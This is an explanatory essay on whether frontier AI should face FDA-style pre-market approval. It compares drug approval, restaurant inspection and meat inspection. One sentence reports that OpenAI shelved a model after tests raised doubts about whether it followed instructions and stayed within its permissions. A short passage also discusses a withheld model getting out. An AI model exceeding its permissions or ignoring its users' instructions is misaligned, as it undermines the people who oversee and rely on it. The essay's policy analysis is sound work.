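# Pre-market approval for regulated products, and whether frontier AI should need it

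## Ways of checking a product, and what an approval gate adds

A health inspector checks a restaurant while it is already serving customers, but a drug company may not sell a new drug until a regulator has judged the results of its trials. The rule for drugs is an example of pre-market approval. Governments apply similar rules to many medical devices and to new types of aircraft, and since about 2017 various researchers, politicians and company heads have proposed one for artificial intelligence. People usually call the idea "an FDA for AI", after the US Food and Drug Administration, which approves drugs and devices.

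Approval is one of four common ways to control a product that might hurt people:

- Inspection: officials check a business or product that is already operating or on sale, and can order changes or shut it down.
- Certification by an outside body: an organisation other than the seller checks the product against a written standard and issues a certificate, which the law may or may not insist on.
- Approval before sale: the firm must test the product, and an authority must agree, on the basis of those tests, before anyone can buy it.
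- Liability and recall afterwards: the firm sells when it likes, pays damages if the product injures someone, and has to take a dangerous product back.

Under inspection and liability, the public uses the product while the checking is still to come. Under approval the product waits.

*Certified Safe* (2024), a policy report that proposes approval for AI models, describes how a recall that came too late led the United States to adopt its approval rule for drugs. In the summer of 1937 Harold Watkins, a chemist at the S.E. Massengill Company, made a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a common treatment for strep infections. The company's laboratory checked its flavour, appearance and fragrance, then the company shipped 633 crates. Nobody tested the liquid for toxicity until a month later, when doctors in Oklahoma reported deaths and an American Medical Association laboratory found that it contained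 diethylene glycol, a poison used in antifreeze. The FDA sent nearly all its inspectors and chemists to collect the drug, but more than 100 people were dead by the time they had the last 234 gallons. In 1938 Congress passed a law requiring firms to submit evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it.

The case is among the most favourable to approval, because the poison was known and a laboratory could find it by testing for it. Other hazards are much harder to test for, and an approval gate helps less with those.

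### Why the test and the veto need each other

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) gives the most careful definition of what it calls approval regulation. A regulator requires a firm to run tests before taking a further step, such as releasing a product, and then uses the test data to decide whether to allow some or all of that step. An approval gate is a rule that combines required testing with a veto, the regulator's power to refuse.

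*Certified Safe* defines the term almost as Carpenter and Ezell do, except that the experiments must "demonstrate its safety". Carpenter and Ezell don't specify what the regulator is looking for, which seems better because many useful drugs have serious side effects, and a regulator that approves them is weighing harm against benefit.

A veto with no tests behind it is merely a barrier to entry, because the official has little evidence to judge a product by. Testing without a veto is also common. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers of certain powerful AI models to report some of their test results to the government, but the reporting rule gave the government no power to stop a release. The requirement also depended on a compute threshold, a set amount of computation used to train a model, and according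 to *Certified Safe* no model had crossed it by the time of that report.

Carpenter and Ezell mainly argue that required testing and the veto strengthen each other. An agency that must decide on the basis of trial results has a reason to set rules for the trials and check that firms followed them, and a firm that needs approval has a reason to comply. Without the veto, the agency could still publish testing guidelines, but a firm could ignore them with little consequence.

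An approval gate also changes the firm's incentives. A company normally wants to launch a product on weaker evidence than a regulator would accept, so it would stop testing earlier if it could decide for itself. With a gate, it keeps testing until the evidence meets the regulator's standard. Most of the cost of a gate therefore comes from the experiments done before the decision.

An approval gate also gives companies a continuing reason to protect their reputation with the regulator. Drug companies earn more from their newest products than from their old ones, partly because of patents, so even a profitable company always has another application on the way. A good reputation with the regulator raises the chance of approval and shortens the expected wait. Something similar could hold for AI developers, who replace their models often, though nobody can observe it until a regulator has the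 power to veto models.

The FDA often approves a drug on condition that the company carries out further studies. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study by Moore and Furberg of new drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, the companies had fulfilled 26 of 85 such commitments, or 31%, and had submitted another 8 for the agency to review. This is weak evidence that firms test less diligently when sales no longer depend on it. Some of the studies may just have been slow, the FDA could still withdraw the drugs, and Carpenter and Ezell note that many important trials also go unreported.

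An approval gate does not replace the other three methods. The FDA also inspects factories, collects reports of harm from drugs already on sale, changes warning labels and can take a product off the market, while courts hear injury claims. Some opponents of AI licensing, such as the policy writer Adam Thierer, argue that liability law and self-regulation could deal with harms from AI. Carpenter and Ezell reply that the case for one method does not rule out another, since many industries have approval alongside other rules. For AI, then, the question is how much a gate would add to whatever else is in place.

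### Frontier models, and what counts as releasing one

The proposals concern frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models among the most capable of their time. Carpenter and Ezell write that these models usually serve many purposes, cost a lot to develop, have useful abilities that people can also misuse, and can create risks for society as well as for individual users.

A developer trains a model by using a great deal of computation to adjust a huge set of internal numbers, called parameters or "weights". Release, also called deployment, means making the model available to people outside the developer. The developer may keep the weights and let customers use the model over the internet, or publish the weights for anyone to download. The developer's own use of the model, called internal use, often begins before release.

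An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. Red teaming is a common kind of evaluation in which testers try to provoke the model into harmful behaviour. A tester has a conflict of interest if it has a financial or other stake in the result, as a company does when it evaluates a model it hopes to sell.

One reason a drug-style approval gate is hard to apply to these models is that it is difficult to say what the product is. A drug is a particular molecule, and regulators can pool the experience of thousands of patients because they all took the same thing. Other people can train a model further on their own data or connect it to software that lets it act in new ways, and either change can alter the risk. Carpenter and Ezell see no clear point at which a modified model becomes a new product that needs a new approval. Regulators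 also can't be sure that a failure in one version after release tells them anything about the next.

Another difference between drugs and AI models is timing. A drug that fails in development usually goes unused, and few people would bother to steal it. An unreleased model can be worth stealing, and the developer can use it internally without ever offering it to customers. *Certified Safe* lists unsanctioned internal use as one way for a firm to evade an approval gate, and proposes that developers get permission before they begin a large training run. Carpenter and Ezell raise the same possibility without endorsing it. Requiring approval only at release is the simplest option, but it leaves everything that happens earlier to the developer.

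### Three questions in one phrase

"An FDA for AI" runs together three questions that a law could answer separately:

1. Must someone test a model before release?
2. Must the tester be independent of the developer?
3. May a bad result block the release?

The FDA must approve a new drug before it can be sold. The drug company runs and pays for the trials, and the agency judges the data. Copying the FDA's system for AI would therefore not give people who want outsiders to test models what they are asking for.

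Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked for all three when he testified to a US Senate subcommittee in May 2023. He wanted a new agency that would license any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. He also wanted specific tests that a model would have to pass before deployment, and audits by experts from outside both the company and the agency. The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, reprints this passage of his testimony in its history of the proposal.

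| Arrangement | Tests before release? | Independent tester? | Can a bad result block release? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US drug approval | Required | Not required; the company runs the trials | Yes, the FDA can refuse |
| Executive Order 14110 (2023, since revoked) | Developers had to report certain results | Not required | No |
| Altman's proposal (2023) | Required | Required, through outside audits | Yes, the agency controls the licence |

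A developer can also choose to hold back a model because of test results. OpenAI shelved its newest model after testing raised doubts about whether it followed users' instructions and stayed within its permissions, according to the Chinese news report *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (凤凰网, October 2026). But a company that holds a model back by choice can change its mind, for instance when a rival launches first. Under an approval gate, someone outside the company would decide whether the model could be released.

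### How the proposal developed

The AI Now Institute traces the idea of FDA-style approval for algorithms to 2017, before today's chatbots. It quotes the legal scholar Andrew Tutt, whose article "An FDA for Algorithms" compared complex drugs to algorithms whose inner workings nobody can see. Olaf Groth, Mark Nitzberg and Stuart Russell later argued for FDA-style trials of algorithms, with trigger points to identify those that need close review, since most code does not.

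The idea of pre-market approval for AI reached Congress in 2023. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor and frequent critic of the AI industry, told senators he favoured safeguards including "an FDA-like regulatory regime for AI" that would weigh the risks and benefits of large-scale deployment. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a bipartisan framework for an AI law that included licensing. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, discussed requiring a government licence to deploy a frontier model widely, and possibly to develop one. The paper cited a January 2022 poll in which 52% of respondents supported a regulator that would approve certain AI systems in advance.

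Thierer and Neil Chilson opposed the idea, calling it a recipe for "technological stagnation". The AI Now Institute, which does not object to strict regulation, saw promise in putting the burden of proof on companies, but worried that certification could become a box-ticking exercise and that the agency could end up serving the firms it oversees.

The best-known recent supporter of pre-market approval for AI is Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist whose work underlies much of modern AI. He made the case on the podcast *Smart Girl Dumb Questions* in October 2026, and Shibu (2026) reported it in the Entrepreneur article *He Helped Create Modern AI*. According to 凤凰网, Hinton said that a company has to convince the FDA before it can sell a drug, which takes a lot of work and something like a billion dollars, and he thought AI should face at least that kind of requirement.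 He also guessed that the situation would become much worse in a year or two.

Hinton seems to have got the idea from politicians or their advisers. 虎嗅网's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), a longer Chinese account of the interview, traces it to a closed briefing for US senators that he had recently attended. This was probably the 16 September briefing led by Senator Bernie Sanders, which KUAR's *The 'godfather' of AI on where the technology is headed* (2026) reports he attended. Hinton considers halting AI unrealistic because it is so useful and profitable, and he was not asking for that. He compared what he wanted to a car's steering wheel rather than its brakes. He also said that large AI companies tend to say they favour reasonable regulation but dislike it once it becomes actual rules.

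In his reported remarks, Hinton clearly says that a developer should have to satisfy a regulator before release, but he is less clear about who should do the testing. 虎嗅网 adds that the evidence should be independently assessed, but its account mixes Hinton's views with the writer's own, and the comparison with drugs would allow the company to run the tests itself.

Hinton and the host also discussed a problem with waiting until release. The host asked whether a model that a company had judged too dangerous to release might get out anyway. Hinton gave no firm answer, but said that a model file does nothing while it sits on a disk, and that the real risk begins when the company runs the model, which it has to do to test it.

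## Health inspection: checking a business that is already open

New York City inspects about 27,000 restaurants and other food businesses a year. New York City Health Department's *What to Expect When You're Inspected* (2016), a guide for their owners, describes the process from permit to closure:

1. The owner applies for a permit. The department refuses if the premises have a serious design fault, such as no hand-washing facility near the food preparation area.
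2. An inspector arrives unannounced at least once a year, at any time when the restaurant is open or handling food.
3. The inspector gives points for each violation, so a high score is bad. According to New York City Health Department's *How We Score and Grade*, food at an unsafe temperature costs at least 7 points, an unwashed salad at least 5 and a badly sanitised utensil at least 2. Fines run from $200 to $2,000 per violation.
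4. The score becomes a letter grade for the front window: 0 to 13 points is an A, 14 to 27 a B, and 28 or more a C. A restaurant that misses an A gets a second unannounced visit, typically within a month, before it has to post the new grade. If it then gets a B or C, it can display a "Grade Pending" card until a hearing.
5. The score also sets the date of the next inspection. New York City Health Department's *Food Service Establishments* gives a restaurant with an A on its first visit 11 to 13 months, and one with 28 points or more only 3 to 5.
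6. The department can close a restaurant if staff can't fix an immediate health hazard before the inspector leaves, or if it scores 28 or more three times in a row. To reopen, the restaurant must pass an inspection while it is still closed to the public.

The city can stop a restaurant from opening or reopening, but these checks are limited. The opening permit depends mostly on the building, and nobody tests the food before the first customer eats it. A kitchen that was clean in March may be filthy in June. Between visits, the system relies on owners behaving well because they don't know when the next inspection will come.

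The department also gives owners the full list of violations and tells them to inspect themselves. Preparing for the inspection is fine here, because a cook who learns to keep food hot enough to pass has made the food safer. Preparation becomes a problem when a firm can raise its score without improving what the score is supposed to measure.

### Do posted grades prevent food poisoning?

Posting a restaurant's inspection grade in its window lets customers help enforce the rules, because they can eat elsewhere if the grade is poor. The best-known evidence that this works comes from Los Angeles County, which had inspected restaurants for years without showing customers the results. In November 1997 a television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens. The county voted for grade cards a month later and began issuing them in January 1998.

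In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), Jin and Leslie treated the change as a natural experiment. They combined Los Angeles County's inspection records for 1996 to 1998 with restaurants' revenue from tax data and with hospital admissions across California. The average hygiene score, where higher is better, rose from about 75 to 90. Roughly 10 points of that rise came from changes in the scoring rules, and mandatory cards added an estimated 4.4. Before the cards, a change in a restaurant's score had no detectable effect on its revenue. Afterwards, revenue rose 5.7% at restaurants with an A and 0.7% at those with a B, and fell 1% at those with a C.

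The hospital result attracted the most attention. Admissions for food-related illness fell by 13.3% in Los Angeles in 1998 and rose by 3.2% in the rest of the state. To rule out other causes, Jin and Leslie also looked at digestive illnesses that don't come from food, which restaurant hygiene should not affect. The idea behind the comparison is:

effect of grading = (ΔF in Los Angeles − ΔF elsewhere) − (ΔD in Los Angeles − ΔD elsewhere)

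Here F is the logarithm of food-related admissions, D is the logarithm of other digestive admissions, and Δ is the change after grading began. They estimated by regression that grading reduced food-related admissions by about 20%.

Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, reproduced this result and then showed that it probably had another cause. They extended the hospital data to cover 1983 to 2009 and added laboratory-confirmed illnesses, which are far more numerous. The longer record revealed a large salmonella outbreak across Southern California that peaked around 1994. Its main source seems to have been a single large egg ranch, and egg producers responded with testing and vaccination. Salmonella then fell throughout the region, including in neighbouring Orange County, which did not grade its restaurants:

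| Salmonella cases per 100,000 people | Los Angeles | Orange County |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1995 | 23.6 | 25.5 |
| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 (Los Angeles begins grading) | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

Ho and his co-authors also ran a placebo test. They applied the original method to the other Southern California counties as if those counties had introduced grading in 1998, and it detected the same "effect" there.

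They also found an error in the regression. It left out a term, which forced food-related and other digestive admissions outside Los Angeles to follow the same trend, although one was falling and the other rising. With the rest of Southern California as the comparison, food-related admissions fell by 0.19 in both places, and other digestive admissions rose by 0.08 in Los Angeles and 0.09 elsewhere. The formula then gives an effect of about zero, while the faulty regression gives −0.28, a fall of roughly a quarter. Correcting the error alone still leaves an apparent fall of 14 to 18% in the original comparison with the whole state, so the outbreak is the more important objection.

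Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion in a reply, *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, but conceded that the decline in Los Angeles was pronounced only relative to central and Northern California, and insignificant relative to the rest of Southern California. Their finding could still hold if the Los Angeles cards had made restaurants cleaner across all of Southern California, but Ho and colleagues had tested for such spillovers and found none that were significant. *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, a further response, added two earlier years of data to the reply's analysis, and the evidence of an effect disappeared.

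The re-analysis is more convincing. It explains the timing of the decline, and both sides agree that the effect disappears in a comparison with the most similar counties. Grading may still prevent some illness. When Ho and colleagues planned a trial near Seattle, they found that hospital admissions for food poisoning were so few and erratic that even a 20% effect would be hard to detect. They also did not examine the findings on scores and revenue.

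Policymakers had relied heavily on the hospital figure. Nearly 30 jurisdictions adopted grading after the 2003 study, and Ho and colleagues found that people cited its illness result in 61% of the adoption debates they identified. CityHealth's *A, B, or C?*, which urges cities to adopt grading, reports a similar 13.1% fall in hospitalizations in Los Angeles.

The evidence that customers respond to hygiene information is stronger. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study with the review site Yelp and the City of San Francisco, found that posting hygiene scores online cut purchase intentions for low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to the others. A prominent warning on the worst restaurants cut purchase intentions by a further 9% and made those restaurants less likely to receive a second warning.

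### What inspectors do with their discretion

Grade cards also changed how inspectors scored restaurants. Before Los Angeles introduced the cards, the distribution of scores was smooth. Afterwards it had a sharp spike at 90, the lowest score that earned an A. Jin and Leslie think the most likely reason is that inspectors overlooked a violation when a restaurant was a point or two short. An inspector who gives an 89 has to face an owner who is about to lose customers, and can avoid the argument by giving a 90.

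An inspector's schedule could also affect a restaurant's score. Someone on the last visit of a long day has a reason to finish quickly, and each violation takes time to record and explain to the owner. The score might then depend on the time of the visit as well as on how clean the kitchen is.

In *Fudging the nudge* (2012), Daniel Ho concluded that differences between inspectors made New York's health inspection grades unreliable and that grading had distorted the city's use of its enforcement resources.

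This inconsistency is tolerable for restaurants. A lenient visit usually does little damage, because another inspector will come within about a year and customers can complain in the meantime. Inconsistency would matter much more in a one-time decision to release something that nobody could take back.

### When too few inspectors come

More than 3,000 state, local and tribal agencies in the US carry out food inspections, often under different versions of the FDA's model food code, according to *Restaurant inspection data may help strengthen foodborne illness prevention* (Pilet, 2026). The FDA oversees food facilities in the United States and abroad, and for years it has inspected fewer of them than the law requires.

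The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted an average of 8,353 domestic and 917 foreign food inspections a year between fiscal years 2018 and 2023. The law requires inspection of every high-risk domestic facility at least once every three years. GAO's *Food Safety* (2025) found that the FDA had missed its domestic targets since fiscal year 2018 and had consistently missed its foreign ones.

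Foreign inspections have since become scarcer. *Foreign Food Safety Inspections Hit Historic Low After Trump Cuts* (Waldman and Roberts, 2025) reported that they had fallen to their lowest level since 2011, excluding the pandemic, and current and former FDA officials blamed staff cuts. *Cyclospora outbreak followed years of declining FDA foreign inspections* (Perrone, 2026) reported that by September 2026 they were down nearly 35% from 2019. The agency is trying one-day inspections to stretch its staff, but former officials say these can't replace visits that may take a week or more to document serious problems. *FDA making plans to end its routine food safety inspections, sources say* (CBS News) described a plan to leave routine food inspections to state and local authorities.

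In summer 2026, lettuce contaminated with cyclospora, a parasite that infects the gut, sickened thousands of people in an outbreak that News From The States' *A summer of recalls exposes holes in the nation's food safety net* (2026) called record-shattering. CBS News' *Farm linked to cyclosporiasis outbreak hadn't been inspected in 7 years* reported that the FDA had not inspected the Mexican farm linked to the outbreak for seven years. An earlier inspection might not have prevented the outbreak, since a farm can pass and become contaminated later. Susan Mayne, a former head of food at the FDA, told Perrone that inspections could never be the only safeguard for such a huge volume of imports.

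The farm could keep selling lettuce through those seven years because an inspection system doesn't make a business wait for the inspector. When an inspectorate is short of staff, businesses stay open and the problem is easy to overlook until people fall ill. A shortage is easier to notice at a regulator that must approve products before they are sold, because it delays those products and gives the firms that want to sell them a reason to complain.

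### Meat inspection as a gate

American meat is inspected more strictly. The Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), part of the Department of Agriculture, puts inspectors in slaughterhouses. The U.S. Code's *Post mortem examination of carcasses and marking or labeling* requires them to examine the carcasses and mark each one "Inspected and passed" or "Inspected and condemned". All meat sold commercially has to pass, according to FSIS's *Inspection of Meat Products*. A plant that only processes meat is supervised less closely. An inspector visits daily but doesn't have to stay all day, according to a Michigan State University bulletin.

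Although people call it inspection, the slaughterhouse rule works as an approval gate. The government checks the product before sale and can refuse it, and the inspector works for the state, unlike the private auditors whom many food plants pay to assess them. Many people seem to want outside testers for AI whose decisions are binding, and the slaughterhouse rule is closer to that than the FDA's drug rules are.

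Drug approval covers a design, so once the FDA approves a drug, the company can make millions of identical pills. Meat inspectors approve carcasses one at a time because animals differ. AI falls in between, since every copy of a model is the same but developers keep modifying their models. One attraction of proposals to place evaluators inside AI companies is that an inspector who is always present doesn't have to settle in advance which changes need a new approval.

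The arrangement still depends on inspectors knowing what to look for. An inspector examining a carcass by eye can find disease or dirt but not salmonella, and a permanent evaluator at an AI company would also be limited by the available tests.

### When inspection is enough

Inspection works best when each failure does little harm, because some people will be hurt before anyone intervenes. It also helps if failures are frequent, so that inspectors can learn which faults matter and penalise minor ones before a major one occurs. The problem has to be visible during a visit or soon afterwards, and reversible, so that closing the business ends the danger. A dirty restaurant meets these conditions fairly well, because most cases of food poisoning are mild, inspectors see the same faults every week, and closing the kitchen prevents further cases.

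Frontier AI only partly meets the first condition. A chatbot that gets a recipe wrong does little harm, and even a more serious mistake may affect only one user. But people worry most about large harms, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. A fault in a popular model is also present wherever people use it, whereas spoiled chicken affects one restaurant's customers.

Ordinary errors in AI models are also frequent enough for a regulator to learn from, but catastrophes are too rare. The regulator can infer little about them from a good record on everyday errors. A restaurant inspector can treat a warm refrigerator as a warning because a long history connects warm refrigerators with sick customers, but an AI inspector would have far less history to rely on.

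Some problems with a released model are much easier to see than others. Users can notice false answers and report them, but someone who uses a model to plan a crime has good reason to hide it. The developer may see the conversation if the model runs on the developer's computers. If the criminal has downloaded the model, probably nobody else will see it.

Whether a developer can reverse a model's release depends mainly on how it released the model. A company that keeps the weights (the model's parameters) private can change the model or switch it off for everyone, which is easier than recalling contaminated food. No one can recall a stolen model or an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. Even switching off a hosted model does not undo what people have already done with its help.

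Inspection after release therefore looks adequate for the everyday faults of models that a developer can withdraw. It is poorly suited to rare and very large harms, and to open-weight models that could cause them. Checking before release could help most in those cases, if a test can find the danger in time.

Inspectors could visit an AI developer without notice, as they visit a kitchen, and check how it guards its weights and what it does with unreleased models. Unlike approval at release, inspection applies to a company that is already operating, so it can cover internal use from the start.

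## Drug approval: from the first human dose to the licence

The first people to take a new drug run a risk, and in the United States the drug company has to ask permission before giving it to them. It has to ask again, with years of trial results, before it can sell the drug.

### The disasters behind the law

Congress built this system in stages, often after a scandal. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) starts with the Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906, which dealt mainly with labels. A seller could depart from a drug's standard formula but had to disclose this on the label. The 1938 law, passed after the sulfanilamide deaths, required evidence of safety before sale, but an application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the FDA objected. A drug could therefore reach the market because the agency was slow.

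Thalidomide exposed another gap in US drug law, this time before approval. Doctors in Europe and elsewhere gave the drug to pregnant women for morning sickness, and it caused severe limb deformities in thousands of babies. In the United States, an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept asking for better safety data, so the drug was not on sale when the birth defects came to light. But the company that wanted to sell it had already sent tablets to more than a thousand American doctors, who gave them to about 20,000 patients. The company called this research and needed no permission. An AI approval requirement that applied only at release would similarly leave earlier use uncovered.

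The 1962 amendments required the FDA's explicit approval for each drug. Companies had to notify the agency before testing a drug on people, and they had to prove that it worked. This last requirement had little to do with thalidomide, which was an effective sedative. Senator Estes Kefauver had spent years investigating drug prices and inflated advertising claims, and the thalidomide scandal gave his bill the support it needed.

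### Following a drug through the trials

Suppose a company has a new pill for heart failure. It tests the molecule on cells and animals, then sends the FDA an Investigational New Drug application (IND) with the results and a plan for the first human trial. The trial can start after 30 days unless the FDA puts it on hold, which it can do if it thinks the volunteers would face an unreasonable risk.

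Carpenter and Ezell point out that this step also makes testing visible. The regulator knows which molecule the company is testing and sees results on roughly the same schedule as the company. An AI developer, by contrast, can run a test on its own computers without anyone outside the company knowing.

Human testing usually has three phases. The success rates and times below come from *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors* (2021), a report on 2011 to 2020 by the trade association BIO and two data firms.

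| Stage | Typical number of people | Main question | Share that go on | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phase 1 | 20 to 80, usually healthy | What dose can people tolerate? | 52% | 2.3 years |
| Phase 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Does the drug seem to work? | 29% | 3.6 years |
| Phase 3 | Several hundred to several thousand patients | Is the benefit real, and is it worth the harm? | 58% | 3.3 years |
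| FDA review | No new patients | Is the evidence good enough? | 91% win approval | 1.3 years |

Multiplying the four rates shows that about 8% of drugs that enter Phase 1 reach the market, after an average of 10.5 years. *Estimation of Clinical Trial Success Rates and Related Parameters* (Wong, Siah and Lo, 2019) used different data and a different way of tracking drugs, and got about 14%.

Companies rarely submit a drug whose trials went badly, so the 91% approval rate doesn't show that the FDA would approve almost anything. The approval requirement has most of its effect earlier, when a company sees poor results and abandons the drug. An AI regulator might also refuse very few models and still change which ones developers submit.

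A pivotal trial, usually in Phase 3, is one that a company relies on for approval. For the heart-failure pill, the company might assign several thousand patients at random to the new drug or a placebo, on top of their usual treatment. Neither the patients nor their doctors would know who was taking which. The company would commit in advance to a main outcome, called the primary endpoint, such as death or admission to hospital.

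The FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft guide for companies, explains that features like these separate the drug's effect from spontaneous changes in the disease, placebo effects and biased observation. Comparing the new pill with an existing one instead of a placebo can leave the result ambiguous. If patients do equally well on both, either both drugs worked in that trial or neither did.

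Testing a drug's safety depends partly on knowing which harms to look for. Carpenter and Ezell give the example of liver damage, which is well studied because many drugs place heavy demands on the liver. Rare reactions are harder to catch. If a drug harms one patient in 10,000 and 3,000 people receive it in a trial, there is about a 74% chance that none of them will be harmed (0.9999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74).

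If the trials succeed, the company submits a new drug application with the data, manufacturing details and a proposed label. FDA reviewers analyse the data themselves, and the agency normally aims to decide within about ten months of accepting the application. They judge whether there is "substantial evidence" that the drug has the effect the company claims, and whether its benefits outweigh its risks. Every drug has adverse effects, and a riskier one needs a larger and more certain benefit. The FDA might therefore approve a cancer drug with side effects it would not accept in a headache pill.

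Approval covers a particular use, which the label describes along with the dose and warnings. Doctors can still prescribe the drug for other uses, which is called off-label use, but the company generally can't promote those uses.

### What the evidence costs

Hinton put the cost of satisfying the FDA at about a billion dollars. Among published estimates of the cost of developing a drug, some are lower and some are higher, largely because researchers use different data and count different costs.

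*Innovation in the Pharmaceutical Industry* (DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen, 2016) estimated that developing an approved drug costs $2.6 billion, using confidential data on ten companies. About $1.4 billion of this was actual spending, including spending on drugs that failed. The rest was the return investors could have earned elsewhere while they waited. *Estimated Research and Development Investment Needed to Bring a New Medicine to Market* (Wouters, McKee and Luyten, 2020) used public accounts and got a median of about $1 billion, but it found data for only 63 of 355 drugs, mostly from smaller companies. *Research and Development Spending to Bring a Single Cancer Drug to Market* (Prasad and Mailankody, 2017) got a median of $648 million for ten cancer drugs. It covered only companies that had got a first drug approved, so it left out companies that spent heavily without getting any drug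 approved.

None of these figures is the cost of the approval requirement, because a company would run some trials even if the law didn't require them. It needs to know which drugs are worth pursuing, and doctors and insurers want evidence too. The cost of one pivotal trial is a better guide to what the requirement adds. Prasad and Makary (2026), in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, put it at $30 million to $150 million.

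A company that was free to sell its heart-failure pill after Phase 2 would have a good reason not to pay for a Phase 3 trial. Success would only confirm what its salespeople were already telling doctors, while failure could destroy the product. The FDA's power to refuse approval reverses that incentive, and the company's need for the agency's trust when it submits its next drug strengthens the effect. The AI Now Institute contrasts this with fines on technology companies, which large firms can budget for.

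### From two pivotal trials to one

For decades the FDA usually wanted two pivotal trials. The 1962 law required "investigations", in the plural, which the agency took to mean at least two, The Independent reported. In 1997 Congress confirmed that the FDA could accept one trial plus "confirmatory evidence", such as research on how the drug acts in the body.

Many drugs have since reached the market on only one pivotal trial, as BioPharma Dive noted. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) found that from 2017 onwards the most common number of studies supporting a new drug was one.

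In February 2026 Martin Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, and Vinay Prasad, then head of its centre for biological products, announced that the agency would by default require one trial instead of two. Requiring a second trial makes it less likely that a useless drug will pass by chance. At the usual statistical threshold, such a drug has a 2.5% chance of looking beneficial in one trial, but only about a 0.06% chance (0.025 × 0.025) of doing so in two. Prasad and Makary accept this arithmetic but think it matters less now that companies understand how their drugs work and can check for the expected changes in the body. They add that two badly designed trials can both mislead, and that reviewers can examine a single trial more closely.

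The number of trials is a poor measure of their quality, but the Phase 3 results suggest that a plausible biological mechanism is an unreliable guide to whether a drug works. Drugs that reach Phase 3 typically have such a mechanism and encouraging results in patients, yet about four in ten go no further. Some are dropped for commercial reasons, but many didn't work.

A second trial can also show that the first result was a fluke, and a company that runs only one trial will not get that evidence. Latham & Watkins' *FDA Revises Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) notes the FDA's warning that a trial finding no effect could cast doubt on a company's other trials.

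Former heads of the FDA's drug centre disagree about the change. Janet Woodcock, who led the centre for more than 20 years, told The Independent that it made sense. Richard Pazdur resigned from the same job in 2025 after disagreeing with Makary about the change. According to BioSpace's *'Just Agree to It'*, Pazdur said that someone had handed him a press release containing a prewritten quotation from him and asked him to agree to it. The new default matters most for common diseases such as heart failure because, as AJMC points out, drugs for cancer and rare diseases were already more likely to win approval on one trial.

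Makary and Prasad have since left the agency, but the FDA kept the one-trial default in the draft guidance it published in June 2026. The agency generally expects either a highly persuasive trial or strong confirmatory evidence, and it may still recommend a second trial. The guidance is not binding, and comments on it were due by 22 September. The law firm Latham & Watkins thinks the guidance mostly describes what the FDA was already doing.

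### Faster routes

Some of the FDA's faster routes shorten the wait without changing the evidence required, while others let a company sell a drug on weaker or different evidence.

| Route | What it changes |
| --- | --- |
| Priority review | The FDA aims to decide sooner |
| Breakthrough designation | The company gets more advice from the FDA during development |
| Accelerated approval (since 1992) | The company can sell the drug on an indirect measure of benefit and confirm the benefit later |
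| National priority voucher (2025) | Selected companies get a shorter review and better access to officials |
| Expedited IND pilot (2026) | Companies work with research institutions to start human trials sooner |
| Plausible mechanism framework (draft, 2026) | Developers of treatments tailored to individual patients can rely more on how the treatment works |

The voucher programme lets one official decide which companies go to the front of the queue. Al-Faruque (2026), in *Diamantas backtracks on Makary’s policies issued in journal articles*, reports that the commissioner or a delegated official makes the final selection, considering national priorities as well as practicality. Kyle Diamantas, the acting commissioner, says that a voucher does not lower the standard of evidence. An AI regulator with a long queue could face pressure to let one official choose which companies go first.

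The IND pilot is part of a wider government effort called Operation TrialBlazer. Wu (2026), in *FDA launches pilot program to speed up early US drug research*, reported its formal launch in September. FDA (2026) told companies that they had been submitting more manufacturing data than a first human trial needs, and that leaving out the extra data could save them 6 to 12 months.

The FDA has also been loosening its approach to rare diseases. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Advances a “Plausible Mechanism” Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development* (2026) describes the February draft on individualised treatments, and Jensen's *FDA ‘reset’ continues with new plan for reviewing rare disease drugs* (2026) reports an October plan for more flexible reviews. Flexibility makes sense when a disease has too few patients for a large trial, because the alternative may be no treatment.

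It is less clear how firm some of these policies are. Makary and Prasad had announced several of them in journal articles. In July 2026 Diamantas told a member of Congress that two of those articles, and the list of frequently asked questions that launched the vouchers, were not official policy. The two articles concerned a type of cancer therapy and the plausible mechanism idea, not the one-trial default. Fierce Biotech's *Makary’s FDA reforms ‘continue to move forward’ despite leadership turmoil* reported that the agency's habit of reversing its earlier guidance had frustrated companies, which have to plan trials years ahead.

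### Approval first, proof later

Accelerated approval relies on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that researchers think will predict a benefit to patients. For a cancer drug, this might be whether tumours shrink, which doctors can see much sooner than whether patients live longer.

Surrogates can predict a drug's benefit very well. The FDA approved the leukaemia drug imatinib in 2001 because it improved patients' blood counts, and Prasad and Makary note that deaths later fell so sharply that the change is visible in national cancer statistics. But a drug can improve a surrogate and still increase deaths. In the 1980s doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, expecting fewer deaths. When the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared two of these drugs with a placebo, patients taking the drugs died more than twice as often.

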